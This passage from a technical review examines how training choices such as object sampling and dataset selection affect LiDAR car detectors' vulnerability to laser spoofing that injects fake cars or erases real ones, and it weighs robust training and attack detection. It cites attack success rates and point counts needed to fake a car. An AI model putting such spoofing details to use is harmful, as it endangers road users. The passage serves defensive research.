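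Zhang, Panse and colleagues trained PHiM with and without LOT on a twentieth of the Waymo data. With LOT, the success rate of removal attacks fell at all six sector widths, by 4 to 5 percentage points at 50 and 60 degrees but by less than 1 point from 20 to 40 degrees. The success rate of injection attacks rose in five of six settings, by up to 6 points. They argue that errors building up in memory could not explain this rise, because LOT filters the input before detection and the attack affects only one scan. They take this as evidence that object sampling is the cause.

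But both versions of PHiM trained with object sampling, and the paper and its appendix report no run without it for any other detector. LOT also raised PHiM's clean mAP from 49.0 to 54.3. A generally better detector would probably find more of the partly erased cars and more of the false ones, whether or not it had trained on pasted objects.

According to the appendix, LOT's memory links neighbouring sectors of the same scan, so the experiment does not show the effect of remembering earlier scans. If all nine detectors were trained with object sampling, as is common, that training may explain why they all accept false cars, but not why some accept more than others.

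Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues found a similar trade-off by changing only the dataset used to train PointPillars. They simulated injection attacks on one sensor with predictable pulses and five sensors with random pulse timing. They counted an attack as successful if any predicted box overlapped the false car.

| Training data | Injection success, predictable pulses | Injection success, random timing (average) |
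|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| Apollo's private data | 88% | 10% |

The detectors trained on nuScenes and Lyft could recognise a car from as few as 10 points, which made them easy to fool with false cars but hard to fool by removing real cars from the scan. Those trained on Waymo and Apollo data showed the opposite pattern. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues suggest that each dataset leads to a different balance between false alarms and missed objects. Training on the sparse 32-beam scans in nuScenes may lead a detector to accept cars with very few points. The detectors may also have differed in their augmentation, so object sampling may also have contributed.

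A direct test would train the same detector with and without object sampling and attack both versions. It should also adjust their confidence thresholds so that both find the same share of real cars, because a detector that reports fewer cars overall will accept fewer false ones.

### What would dropping object sampling cost?

Lehner and colleagues trained PointPillars on KITTI both ways for their work on deformed cars, keeping the other standard augmentations. The table shows the AP for cars.

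| Test | With object sampling | Without |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI, easy | 88.2 | 83.8 |
| KITTI, moderate | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| KITTI, hard | 74.6 | 68.3 |
| Waymo | 40.9 | 37.9 |
| CrashD, normal, repaired | 65.2 | 50.4 |
| CrashD, normal, crashed | 43.7 | 36.4 |
| CrashD, rare, crashed | 22.5 | 20.0 |

Without object sampling, AP falls by 3 points on moderate KITTI cars and by 6 on hard ones, which are often far away or partly hidden. Most of the robust training methods reduce AP by less than this. On intact cars in CrashD, the loss is 15 points. It would be hard to justify losing this much accuracy on real cars for an unproven gain against a rare attack.

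A better option might be to keep object sampling but delete the points behind each pasted car and any part of the car that another object hides, so that occlusion matches a real scan. This could teach a detector to assign lower confidence to sparse cars with background points visible through them. It would help less against a dense, well-placed fake car, because its occlusion would also look realistic.

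### Would existing robust training help?

*A workflow for generating synthetic LiDAR datasets in simulation environments* (2025) suggests that adversarial training may reduce the risk from spoofing, but it does not test this. The closest experiment is the comparison by Xu, Guo and colleagues. Its adversarial training included the simulated laser attacks themselves, so it doesn't show whether training on other kinds of changes helps against lasers.

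Training on small shifts should be most useful against the 10 cm distance errors that Jin and colleagues produced with radio waves. Their attacker has no access to the detector, so the errors don't follow its gradients. Training on random jitter might therefore work just as well.

Robust training is a poor match for laser attacks that remove points. Zhang, Hou and Yuan trained against the removal of 2% of a scan's points, while a laser can remove nearly all the points on a target. Ordinary detectors already tolerate large losses. In road tests by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, the attack apparently had to remove at least 95% of a pedestrian's points to hide the person completely. INTACT, which trains on scans with most of the important points missing or displaced, might help when a few points survive. Tests of INTACT against removal should also measure injection attacks, because a detector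 that learns to recognise cars from very few points may become easier to fool with injected points.

Robust training rarely teaches a detector to reject something that looks like a car. Training with random roof objects or deformed cars teaches it to keep finding a car despite unusual points. Adversarial training adds too few points to form convincing objects and leaves the true boxes unchanged. Training with deformed cars did reduce PointPillars' false alarms in CrashD's empty car park, but deliberate forgeries did not cause those false alarms.

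In 2020, *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* proposed a more suitable kind of training, in which the detector learns which points should block others from view. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues object that this defence assumes an attacker can inject only a few imprecise points. They injected more than 6,000 into the older sensor, and faking a convincing car directly ahead takes only about 2,000. The defence may still be useful on newer sensors, where an attacker has less control over the points.

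Checking for signs of an attack may be more promising than trying to recover the hidden object. *Shadow-Catcher* (2020) looks for false objects by examining the shadows that solid objects should leave in a scan. Removal attacks on newer sensors often leave a patch of randomly scattered points, which Sato, Suzuki and colleagues think software could easily recognise. They suggest the car could then slow down, although they consider the safest response an open problem. Fog and snow also scatter points and erase objects, so such an alarm would need testing in real bad weather before use.
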